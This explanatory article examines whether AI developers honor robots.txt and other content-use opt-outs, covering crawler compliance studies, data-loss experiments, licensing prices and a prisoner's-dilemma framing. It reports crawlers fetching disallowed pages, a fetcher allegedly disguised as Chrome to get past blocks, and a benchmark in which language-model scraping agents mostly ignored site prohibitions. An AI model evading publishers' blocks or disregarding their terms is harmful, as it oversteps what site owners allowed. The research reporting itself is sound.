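# When honoring content-use signals is a stable equilibrium among AI developers

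## What are content-use signals, and who sends them?

A content-use signal is a machine-readable statement by a website or rightholder of how others may use its content. Most signals are in robots.txt, a plain text file that a website keeps at a fixed address for visiting programs to read. A signal that a use is not allowed is called an opt-out, and many publishers have opted out of AI training since large language models arrived. A publisher here is anyone who puts content on the web, from a newspaper to a single artist. The signals are meant for developers, the organizations that train or run AI models on content taken from the web.

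A developer that honors an opt-out gives up data, money or speed, and compliance is largely voluntary. Rivals face the same choice, so a competitor may train on the pages that the developer excludes. Whether developers will keep honoring opt-outs under that pressure is a question for game theory, and the answer depends on what the signals look like, who writes them and how much work it takes to honor one.

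### How a crawler reads robots.txt

A crawler is a program that visits web pages one after another and copies them. A short robots.txt file might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

Each block is a group, and its User-agent line names the crawlers it applies to. GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, follows the group with its own name and ignores the first group. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) explains that, within a group, the rule with the longest matching path applies. The address /press/2026.html matches both "/" and "/press/", and the second is longer, so GPTBot may fetch that page. It may not fetch anything outside the press folder. A crawler without a group of its own follows the group marked with an asterisk and may fetch everything except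 the drafts. Crawlers can keep a copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so changes may not reach them immediately.

Nothing in this procedure blocks access. The server hands out pages whether or not the visitor has read robots.txt, and the visitor supplies its own name. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft standard for newer signals, likewise says that "Preferences are not a security mechanism." A publisher who wants to keep a program out has to refuse its requests, for instance with a paywall or a server setting that returns an error to certain visitors.

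### Access and use

AI developers use training crawlers to collect pages for training models, search crawlers to collect pages for a search index, and user-triggered fetchers to get a page when someone asks a chatbot about it. OpenAI runs one of each (GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User), and Search Engine World's *Tracking OpenAI* describes how a site can admit the search crawler while refusing the training crawler. Most user-triggered fetchers ignore robots.txt, according to Fox's *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (2026). PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that OpenAI's documentation no longer included the statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt.

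All these rules specify which programs may fetch which pages. Publishers usually object to how a page is used, and access rules can't distinguish between uses when one crawl feeds several products. *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026), an account of a 2024 meeting of engineers, AI companies and publishers, describes such shared crawls as very common. Many search engine operators also train models, and many models are trained on pages that a third party crawled. When the same crawl serves both search and training, a publisher who can only refuse access must choose between staying visible in search and keeping its pages out of training.

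Google-Extended is a name that a site can put on a User-agent line in robots.txt to control how Google uses its pages after crawling them. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* explains that it governs whether the pages may be used to train future Gemini models and as source material for answers in some Gemini products. So a robots.txt rule that looks like it controls access may control use instead.

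### The formats on offer

The most common way to refuse training is still to name crawlers one by one, as in the example above. Nottingham and Krishnan's participants complained that publishers had to consult every AI company's instructions and then keep checking for new companies. Naming crawlers is also ambiguous, because the owner of a site that blocks only GPTBot may object to OpenAI in particular or may not have heard of any other crawler.

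The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) lets a site state directly that it reserves the right of text and data mining. The site can do this in a small file, in the headers sent with a page, or in a tag inside the page. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium finished the specification in May 2024, outside the consortium's standards track. Few sites adopted it. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) surveyed websites in five European countries and found TDMRep opt-out files on 1 to 173 domains per country.

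In September 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for other sites, introduced Content Signals, which add a line to robots.txt such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. A third label, `ai-input`, covers feeding pages into AI answers. Omitting a label neither grants nor refuses permission, so a site can refuse training without stating a preference on the other uses. But the new line works only on crawlers programmed to look for it. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software discards robots.txt lines it does not recognize.

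The fourth route runs through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, including the one for robots.txt. It chartered a working group on AI preferences in January 2025, as it recounted in *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). The group is writing two documents. Keller and Thomson's vocabulary defines the uses that a publisher can allow or refuse, while Illyes and Thomson's attachment draft specifies where the statement goes, either in a page's headers or in robots.txt:

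```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Here the publisher lets every crawler in and asks them not to train on its content. Access and use now have separate lines, but Illyes and Thomson attach use preferences only to paths that a crawler may fetch. A page behind a Disallow line therefore carries no use preference, even if a copy of it turns up somewhere else.

Much of the group's effort has gone into definitions, since these determine what counts as a violation. In August 2026 Keller and Thomson defined AI model training as using an item "to modify the learned parameters of an AI model" that generates synthetic content. Their December 2025 version covered only foundation models, the large general-purpose kind. The newer wording plainly covers a company training a small, specialized image generator, which could have argued that the older wording didn't apply to it. Search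 is defined as an application that mainly directs people to the original page, with a link and without generated summaries. There is still no agreed category for uses in between, such as a chatbot answer composed from freshly fetched pages.

As of late 2026, none of this is a standard. On its IETF page, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group had set August 2026 as its target for both documents. Another pair of drafts appeared that month instead, and the vocabulary draft opens with a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) reported in November that the training and search definitions were close to settled and that the argument over AI answers continued. Even as standards, the drafts would bind nobody. Keller and Thomson leave the recipient free to follow a preference or not, and the group said again at a March 2026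 meeting, according to IETF notes, that it is building no enforcement mechanism. Separately, an Anthropic engineer proposed the shared training token on 30 October 2026. It is a robots.txt group called `__usage_ai-training`, meant to let one entry address all participating developers.

### Who writes the signal

Lawenda tested the natural assumption that when a site opts out of AI training, its owner made that decision and wrote the opt-out. EU copyright law permits mining of lawfully accessible content unless the rightholder has reserved the use, which presupposes that the rightholder decides. Lawenda took every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain recorded in recent crawls by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. In October 2026 he tried to visit them all and reached 3,445,751 sites. He added a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak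 registry to check what the archive's lists had missed. For each site he collected robots.txt and the other places where an opt-out could appear. He then compared the files with the templates of known platforms and with one another, because identical files on hundreds of sites are unlikely to reflect hundreds of separate decisions.

Only 45,837 sites, about 1.3 percent, had an opt-out, with rates ranging from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. Platforms and hosting companies had written 78 percent of the opt-outs on the Czech list by default, 71 percent of those on the Slovak list, and 15 to 20 percent of those in the other three countries.

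One company, the e-commerce platform Shoptet, accounts for most of the Czech and Slovak figure. Archived copies of 25 of its shops show that a no-training line appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which looks like a single software release. When Lawenda opened a trial shop in November, the no-training option was already selected. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would drop from 3.82 to 0.84 percent.

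Few site owners opt out when they have to do it themselves. At most 2.1 percent of sites carry the opt-out when the owner must turn it on, as with Squarespace's setting or Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt, compared with 60 to 95 percent on platforms that opt sites out by default.

The headline shares may overstate the role of defaults. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler tend to be missing from its lists, and those sites often have a hand-picked or optional block. In the Slovak registry sample, which does not have this gap, defaults account for 30 percent of opt-outs instead of 71 percent. On the other hand, Lawenda's category of files written for an individual site probably overcounts owners' own work, because 43 percent of those files looked machine-generated. The data also come from only five Central European countries, a narrow base for claims about the English-language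 web. The basic finding that intermediaries send a good part of the signals still holds despite these limits.

Lawenda calls the result delegated consent. When a developer finds `ai-train=no` on a Czech shoe shop's site, the merchant may agree with it, may never have seen the setting, or may be annoyed to learn of it. Keller and Thomson note that a preference in robots.txt implies only that the server is its source. It is legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's own decision, and a developer looking for an excuse to ignore opt-outs could plausibly argue that nobody really chose them.

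That excuse is weakest for the content that developers probably want most. Popular sites opt out far more often than obscure ones, and the gap remains after Lawenda removes all the platform templates. Among the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31 percent opt out. If most owners never touch the setting, the absence of an opt-out is also very weak evidence of whether an owner would mind developers using the content.

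The people who made the content may have had no say in these signals. Site administrators control robots.txt, so a photographer whose pictures appear on a magazine's site, or a writer on a social network, depends on the administrator to set the signal. OpenAI's position paper for the 2024 workshop called robots.txt an incomplete solution for this reason.

Within a month, one platform can change the signals that thousands of sites send, so a few software companies that are not AI developers partly determine how much data a developer loses by honoring those signals.

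### What honoring can demand

Honoring a signal means not using the content in a way the sender has refused, whether the developer fetched it or got it from someone else. Defection means using content against its signal while rivals honor the signals on content they use. How much a developer must do to honor a signal depends on how it got the content.

The easiest signal to honor is a request not to fetch a page, because the crawler only has to read the file and stay away. It is harder to fetch a page for search and then keep it out of training, because the developer has to store the preference with the page and check it whenever it assembles a training set. Honoring the shared training token requires roughly this. In the newest promises, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said they will support the token. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*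 (Rijo, 2026) gives dates of 1 February 2027 for Microsoft, early 2027 for Google and "the coming months" for OpenAI. It reports that Anthropic has started on the software but has not given a date.

Signals are harder to honor in bought and archived data, because a robots.txt file isn't copied along with a page and preferences embedded in the content are easy to strip out. In Lawenda's figures, between 18 percent (Hungary) and 53 percent (Poland) of sites that opt out by naming crawlers also block Common Crawl's. The rest have refused at least one AI company but left their pages open to an archive that the company can train on. A developer that honors signals in the full sense would have to look up the preferences of every site in such an archive and filter it accordingly.

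Microsoft's promise covers only its own crawling, which leaves this case open. Cooper notes that the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, who include most of the largest American and European developers, have made a broader commitment to follow sites' machine-readable preferences.

The promises to honor opt-outs do not extend to models that have already been trained. Taken strictly, an opt-out that arrives after training would require the developer to retrain or retire the model, since no one can simply remove a page from it. Google-Extended applies to future generations of Gemini, and under Illyes and Thomson's draft, a changed preference takes effect only once a crawler has read the new file and fetched the page again.

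### Equilibrium, and what makes one stable

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. For example, two bakers in a village might both close on Sundays. Either would earn more by opening alone, but if both opened, they would split the same customers and lose their day off. Each plans to stay closed as long as the other does, and to open every Sunday once the other has opened. A baker who cares enough about future Sundays will stay closed, because opening would bring one day of extra earnings but end all later Sundays off. Neither gains by changing plans alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium.

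To be stable in the sense needed for content-use signals, an equilibrium must meet three further conditions. First, its threats must be credible, meaning that the players would want to carry them out. The bakers' threat is credible because a baker who stays shut on Sundays while a rival opens loses customers. Second, the arrangement must survive occasional errors and false alarms. If one baker leaves the lights on while doing the accounts, the other should not conclude that the truce is over. Third, it must survive new entrants, such as another baker who never agreed to the truce.

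A developer that honors opt-outs is like a baker who closes on Sunday, and one that defects is like a baker who opens while the other stays closed. Both bakers opening every Sunday is also an equilibrium, because a baker who closed alone would only lose trade. Showing that honoring opt-outs can be an equilibrium therefore does not show that developers will end up there.

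## Do AI developers honor the signals now?

Large developers' training crawlers mostly stay off pages that robots.txt disallows, but user-triggered fetchers often open such pages anyway. Researchers and companies have measured this several times since 2024, but nearly all of them counted visits to web pages, which doesn't show whether developers also keep refused content out of training.

### Training and search crawlers

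In the cleanest test, *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) built two small websites and logged every request to them from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers with a single asterisk rule, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers individually by name. The researchers identified crawlers by the names in their requests and checked those names against network addresses that the companies publish or that other people had linked to the same crawler.

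Nine AI crawlers visited without the researchers prompting them. Seven respected robots.txt: the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, OpenAI's search crawler, and the crawlers of Amazon and Apple. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once, although the researchers had not asked ChatGPT to do so, and did not read robots.txt.

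The results match the companies' promises fairly well. Six of the seven crawlers that obeyed robots.txt belong to organizations that had promised in their documentation to respect it. Liu and colleagues found no such promise from ByteDance.

The test covers only nine of the 24 AI names on the researchers' list. Three are settings like Google-Extended with no crawler behind them, and 12 are crawlers that never visited, including PerplexityBot, the search crawler of the AI search company Perplexity. The sites also held nothing a developer would miss, which made them an easier test than a newspaper's archive would be.

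In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) followed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days on 36 working websites of one institution and varied how strict the robots.txt rules were. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules. Some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

The drop in compliance under stricter rules is consistent with operators weighing what they lose by complying, since a stricter rule leaves a crawler with fewer pages. But compliance can also drop without any such weighing, because a program that never reads robots.txt will often comply with a lenient rule by accident and will break a strict one. The 130 bots also all gave their own names, and operators who hide their bots' names may behave worse.

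### User-triggered fetchers

In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open pages on the test sites. Both assistants read robots.txt and did not fetch the pages. The researchers then tested the top 5,000 custom apps in ChatGPT's store, some of which fetch pages through crawlers that other companies run. They told each app to open a page and identified 23 separate outside crawlers from the server log.

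Only one of the 23 obeyed robots.txt. Twenty never requested the file, and another usually didn't. The last one tried to, but a bug made it fetch the file incorrectly. To a website operator, such a bug can look much like defiance, so any arrangement that punishes defectors may also punish developers who tried to comply.

Cui, Zha and colleagues got the opposite result for ChatGPT itself in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*. They set up a server whose robots.txt allowed ChatGPT-User everywhere except one folder, then asked ChatGPT to summarize a page in that folder. ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt but fetched the page anyway. Both results can be right, because Liu and colleagues had closed a whole site rather than one folder, and the two teams may have tested different versions of OpenAI's software.

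Cui and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for current prices and rankings from five sites that disallow ChatGPT-User, including Amazon and Billboard. Between 36 and 60 percent of the answers were correct, depending on the site. This is weaker evidence than the server log, since prices and chart positions can also appear on other websites.

When Cui and colleagues did this work, OpenAI stated in its documentation that ChatGPT-User followed robots.txt, so the fetch they logged violated that policy. OpenAI removed the statement on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). It now says robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person initiates the visit, so the same fetch would no longer violate its stated policy.

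Similarly, Perplexity says its fetcher, Perplexity-User, generally ignores robots.txt. Google adopted the same approach for Google-Agent in March 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that all three of its bots follow robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages for people using Claude.

The argument for the exemption is that the fetcher acts for a person, as a browser does, and browsers don't check robots.txt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the robots.txt standard doesn't clearly cover fetches that a user triggers, so a rule against all crawlers might leave some doubt about whether the publisher meant to refuse them. But a site that disallows ChatGPT-User by name has refused exactly this kind of visit.

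This disagreement could cost Anthropic customers. If it keeps to its policy, Claude has to do without pages that ChatGPT and Perplexity can read, and users may switch to those products.

The most recent large count comes from TollBit, which monitors bots on publishers' sites. In the first half of 2026, about 15 percent of identified AI page fetchers on European sites reached disallowed pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. The violations were concentrated in a few bots. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. ChatGPT-User did so on the most sites, and more sites disallow it than any other fetcher.

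TollBit has a commercial interest in these numbers. The website that carries its *State of the Bots* (2026) also advertises bot paywalls and licensed access to content, which publishers have more reason to buy if they think robots.txt doesn't work. TollBit counts every request to a disallowed address as a bypass, regardless of what the operator has promised. Its total therefore includes both broken promises and fetches that OpenAI and Perplexity openly reserve the right to make.

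A low count of violations also doesn't show that a bot honors the signals, because, as PPC Land points out, a bot can't break a rule that a site hasn't set. Only 9 percent of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26 percent in North America.

Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* gives a much more favorable figure, putting bots' compliance with robots.txt at 98.5 percent across more than 5,000 websites. Known Agents also has an interest in the result, because it sells bot tracking and automatic robots.txt files and so benefits if robots.txt works. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the 98.5 percent covers bots of every kind. Conventional search engines and marketing tools account for over 40 percent of the bot traffic on these sites, and AI assistants that fetch pages for users for only 3.8 percent. If the compliance rate is a share of all bot visits, the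 assistants could ignore robots.txt on more than a third of their visits and the overall rate could still be 98.5 percent.

### Visitors without a name

All of these counts depend on bots identifying themselves. Many scrapers pass for human visitors, as Digiday noted in its report on TollBit's data for late 2025. The first issue of TollBit's *State of the Bots* reported that unidentified programs scraped the average site almost as often as identified AI bots did in the last quarter of 2024. Such traffic doesn't show which developers, if any, ended up with the pages.

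TollBit already suspected Perplexity of using another name to keep reading sites that had blocked its crawler, because those sites still received visitors through links in Perplexity's answers. That is possible, but Perplexity could also have found the links in an older copy of the sites or in another company's search results.

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading sites' blocks on crawling. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, closed them to all crawlers in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers described what was on the pages. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests arrived from a program that posed as Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It estimated this traffic at three to six million requests a day. When Cloudflare ran the same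 test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for a small fraction of the requests Cloudflare had counted. It also argued that an assistant is not crawling when it opens a page at a user's request, and it called the post a sales pitch by Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots.

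Perplexity's reply addresses the traffic estimate better than the access to closed domains. If Cloudflare misattributed the BrowserBase traffic, its estimate of millions of disguised requests a day is wrong. But misattribution can't explain how Perplexity described pages on unindexed domains that were closed to it. To defend that access, Perplexity has to argue that fetches for users are exempt, which doesn't explain why a fetcher would need to be disguised as Chrome.

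Across these measurements, crawlers seem to comply best when outsiders can easily see who is responsible for them. In Liu and colleagues' test, the large companies' named training crawlers did well, and the little-known crawlers behind ChatGPT's apps did badly. One possible reason is that a well-known company has more of a reputation to lose. But most of those app crawlers are also user-triggered fetchers, so the type of program could also explain the difference. Bytespider is an exception, since it belongs to a very visible company and broke the rules under its own name.

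### AI agents with a scraping task

Anyone can now give a language model a browsing tool to collect pages, so developers' own crawlers are only part of the traffic. In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested six models in this role. They gave each model a tool for fetching web addresses and told it to scrape the landing page of each of 1,626 popular sites that prohibit scraping. A model counted as complying if it fetched no content page, though it could read robots.txt and the site's terms of service.

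The neutral prompt contained only the instruction to scrape the page. The legal-warning prompt also included the text of robots.txt, the terms of service, and a statement that the model was legally required to comply.

| Model | Compliance with a neutral prompt | Compliance with a strong legal warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near zero | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near zero | 85.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | near zero | 62.7% |
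| GPT-5.2 | near zero | 60.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | near zero | 13.8% |

Much of this noncompliance violates a site's terms of service rather than its robots.txt. On 1,024 of the 1,626 sites, the prohibition appears only in the terms of service, so a program that followed robots.txt perfectly would still fetch the page and count as a violator. In 70 percent of the violations for which a model stated a reason, the model found no restriction in robots.txt and disregarded the terms.

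On the other 602 sites, robots.txt did contain a prohibition, but it may not have applied to the tool Imperial and colleagues used. They counted a file as prohibiting scraping if it named an AI crawler such as ClaudeBot. Their tool identified itself as AcademicResearchBot, so a rule for ClaudeBot did not apply to it.

Even so, five of the six models complied on almost none of the sites under the neutral prompt, so they must have scraped nearly all of those 602 sites as well. Some of the 602 closed their pages to every crawler, but that evidently did not stop the models.

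The experiment does not measure how the companies' own crawlers behave. A well-behaved crawler runs code that checks robots.txt before each visit, but the agents in this experiment checked it only if the model decided to. The warning's large effect suggests that agents' compliance is largely a design choice. Imperial and colleagues propose that developers put similar instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's request. Developers could also build the check into the browsing tool, so that it doesn't depend on the model's decision.

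### Fetching and training

A visit to a disallowed page shows that a crawler broke an access rule. The absence of visits is much weaker evidence that a developer honors the site's signals, because the developer can train on the site's content without sending its own crawler there.

Common Crawl's archive is the most obvious route. Cui and colleagues collected robots.txt files from 582,281 popular domains and found 1,583 that blocked GPTBot completely but gave Common Crawl's crawler full access. The academic publisher Elsevier, for example, blocks GPTBot and Google-Extended on its main site but lets Common Crawl copy everything.

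For some opt-outs, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer complies, because compliance leaves no trace in a site's server logs. Googlebot fetches a page whether or not the site has refused training through Google-Extended, and any difference in how Google uses the page arises later, inside the company. Applebot-Extended works the same way for Apple. When a site admits OpenAI's search crawler but refuses its training crawler, the owner cannot check what OpenAI does with the search copy.

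Cui and colleagues tried to get around this by testing the models directly. They took articles from sites that disallow AI crawlers and kept only sentences that a Google search found almost nowhere else. They gave a model one sentence, asked it for the next, and counted the real next sentence as memorized if the model's answer was nearly identical. Of 1,796 sentences published before 10 May 2023, they counted 112 as memorized by Gemini 1.0 Pro, 95 by Claude 3 Haiku, 65 by GPT-4o-mini and 33 by Cohere's Command-R.

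These counts are probably too high. The researchers could not directly control which words these closed models chose, so they put the words of the real next sentence into the prompt and told the model to use them. A good language model will sometimes put given words in the right order without having seen the original. The evidence is better for models whose weights are public. For these, Cui and colleagues used a different procedure, which produced no false matches when they first checked it on a model with known training data. Google's Gemma 2 9B came close to the original on 45 of the sentences and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 26, so at least some of the text was probably in their training data.

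But memorization alone does not show that a developer ignored an opt-out. The articles are from before May 2023 and the robots.txt files are from 2024, so the developers may have collected the text before the publishers refused. Publishers could not have refused GPTBot by name before OpenAI announced it in August 2023. The developers could also have licensed the text, which would make its use legitimate, or obtained it from a reseller, which would not make its use legitimate if the publisher had already opted out. A publisher could avoid the timing problem by opting out first, then planting unique text on its pages and checking whether later models reproduce it.

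## What does a developer gain by ignoring a signal?

A developer that trains a general-purpose model seems to gain little from opted-out pages, at least in the small models researchers have tested. Medical text, recent text and pages that answer a user's question are probably worth more. The size of the gain helps determine whether trust in one another is enough for developers to honor opt-outs, or whether someone has to punish those who don't.

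### How much text publishers have refused

Few sites opt out, but those that do include many popular ones, which supply a good deal of the text that developers want. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, unrelated to the shared training token. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that in less than a year robots.txt rules had come to restrict about 5 percent of the tokens in C4 and other large training collections. Terms of service restricted nearly 45 percent, but because they are written for human readers, a crawler can't look up a refusal in them as it can in robots.txt.

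In a newer count, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined robots.txt files collected in September 2025 from the million most visited websites and found that 10.6 percent of the sites refused GPTBot completely. The share was 25.2 percent among the top thousand sites and 34.2 percent among 3,668 news outlets. Among outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates highly factual, it was 55.4 percent, compared with 3.7 percent among those rated low. A developer that honors opt-outs therefore loses a larger share of highly factual news than of unreliable news. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of large image-and-caption collections, found that more than 80 percent of the robots.txt files that named any given AI crawler barred it from the whole site.

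The loss is larger in FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of English pages that a classifier selected from Common Crawl for their educational value. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu pages from popular domains and found that over 20 percent of the tokens from before 2024 came from domains that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) filtered the same collection using robots.txt files from January 2025 and lost only 8 percent. Some of the difference may come from sampling rather than new refusals, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti left out less popular sites, which opt out less often.

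### What a model loses without the text

Fan and colleagues measured the data compliance gap, the difference in performance between a model trained on all the data and one trained only on pages that robots.txt permits. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each of two versions of FineWeb-Edu, one complete and one without the pages that refused AI crawlers. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the complete version averaged 42.5 percent and the model that honored opt-outs averaged 42.8 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. When they also removed 1,158 news sites to simulate every news publisher opting out, the average was 42.6 percent.

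Copies explain part of this, because newspapers' articles also turn up on blogs and other sites that don't refuse crawlers. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words with pages from the *New York Times*. These made up 0.354 percent of the complete collection and 0.267 percent of the filtered one, so filtering reduced their share by only about a quarter. A developer that honored opt-outs strictly would have to find and drop the copies too, and the experiment doesn't measure the effect of doing so.

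The model that honored opt-outs did worse on facts from tables and lists and on false claims that researchers had worded to mislead. Training on opted-out medical sites also raised scores slightly. Fan and colleagues took a model that had learned from 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without opted-out medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central. Adding those sites raised its score on questions from biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and its score on public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. However, opted-out mathematics and science pages also raised the second score, by 1.1 points, and in a shorter run the medical sites did not improve the first score at all.

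Larger models may lose more when opted-out pages are excluded, because they memorize more of their training text and a rare fact on one of those pages is more likely to make a difference. Fan and colleagues' models barely learned from the *New York Times*. On four-choice questions about its articles, where guessing gives 25 percent, they scored 28.9 percent with all the data and 27.5 percent without the opted-out pages. Both models were also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment measures the effect of losing particular sites but not the effect of having less text overall. A leading developer that already uses nearly all the good text it can find would face both effects.

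The largest test of honoring opt-outs comes from Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public research institutions (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025). The team collected robots.txt files in January 2025 and applied them to crawls going back to 2013, so they also removed pages that were crawled before a site opted out. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages. The team then trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

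*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports on the successor, which follows the same rule. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 70.5 percent on MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. Three other models of similar size whose makers also publish their training data scored between 62.0 and 67.1 percent. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 72.4 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has 9 billion parameters, scored 83.7 percent. The larger Apertus model also trails the strongest models with downloadable weights on most measures.

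Several differences besides opt-outs could help explain the 13-point gap to Qwen3.5. The Apertus team also left out material under restrictive licenses and used a training method that suppresses memorization, and the developers have different budgets and methods. The previous Apertus model of the same size scored 60.6 percent under the same opt-out rule, so the gain of about ten points in roughly a year came from other improvements. But the team had some help from models whose developers may not have honored opt-outs. A Qwen model graded answers during training, and the larger Apertus model learned from example answers written by 24 models.

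The amount of data a developer loses by honoring signals also depends on how it treats sites that have stated no preference. The Apertus team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission. For one collection of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues calculated that dropping the sites known to refuse would remove about 2 percent of the data, while keeping only sites in their robots.txt database would remove about 96 percent. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a stricter rule for another open model, whose developers dropped web pages from sites without a robots.txt file. Honoring opt-outs doesn't require this, since a site without the file has refused nothing, but developers would lose much more data if they had to ask first.

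### What permission costs

A developer that wants opted-out text can also buy a license. If the publisher is willing to sell, defecting saves the developer at most the price, so license prices put a ceiling on the temptation. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, collected prices from deals made between 2020 and 2025:

| Content | Price |
|---|---|
| News Corp's newspapers, to OpenAI | over $250 million for five years |
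| Reddit's posts, to Google | $60 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith's magazines and websites, to OpenAI | $16 million a year |
| HarperCollins books | $5,000 per title |
| Video footage | $1 to $4 per minute |
| Independent music | €0.30 to €2 per track |

The News Corp deal comes to about $50 million a year. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2024 revenue at more than $3.5 billion, so one of the most expensive known licenses cost less than 2 percent of that. A large developer can afford several such deals, but a small one may be unable to afford even one.

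The known prices are a small sample. Jia and colleagues found 73 public deals, 24 of them made by OpenAI. Amounts were disclosed for only 16, and these totaled $677.3 million. Most sellers were companies that own or host a great deal of content. A developer can't negotiate with every small site that opts out, and where no one is selling a license, there is no price to cap what the developer gains by ignoring the signal.

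Prices may also be a misleading measure of what the text is worth for training. News Corp's payment includes credits for OpenAI's software. Buyers may also be paying to avoid a lawsuit. Jia and colleagues mark four deals as subject to litigation and suspect that the prospect of going to court influenced them.

A developer that holds a license also has a reason to care whether its rivals honor signals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other papers allow OpenAI's crawlers but refuse those of other AI companies. A rival that ignores the refusal gets the content OpenAI pays for without paying for it.

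### Old text and fresh text

Copying a newspaper's archive is a one-time gain. The developer can reuse the copy in later models even if the newspaper then blocks its crawler. Future articles are a recurring gain because the developer has to return for them, so the newspaper can end that gain by blocking the crawler.

Some licenses reflect this difference. HarperCollins charges once per book, while Google pays Reddit every year for access that includes new posts. But the prices don't show how much buyers value each kind, since a five-year deal with a newspaper group can cover both its archive and its future articles. Jia and colleagues count only three deals with recurring payments.

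Fan and colleagues' results are mainly about old text, which many other sites have copied or paraphrased. They offer much less evidence about a chatbot answering a question about this morning's news. A user-triggered fetcher may need a page that did not exist an hour ago. If the publisher has refused it access, the chatbot has to find another source or give a worse answer, so the developer gains from ignoring the refusal each time a user asks such a question.

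The difference also affects what a publisher can threaten. Blocking a defector cuts off future articles, which hurts a company that answers questions about the news but does little to a developer that wanted the archive and already has it.

### One round between two developers

Suppose two developers sell competing models and each decides whether to honor opt-outs. The table shows one developer's payoff over a period such as a year, in arbitrary units. The rival's payoffs follow the same pattern.

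| | Rival honors | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer honors | R = 10 | S = 3 |
| Developer defects | T = 16 | P = 6 |

If both developers honor the signal, each earns 10. If only one ignores it, that developer earns 16, because it has data that its rival lacks and wins some of the rival's customers, while the rival earns 3. If both ignore it, neither has an advantage, and publishers respond by blocking AI crawlers and suing, so each developer earns only 6.

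In a single round, each developer does better by defecting whatever the other does. A developer earns 16 instead of 10 by defecting if its rival honors, and 6 instead of 3 if its rival defects. Both therefore defect and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each by honoring. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium. Promising to honor doesn't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep theirs. Only something outside the single round, such as the prospect of meeting again, can change this outcome.

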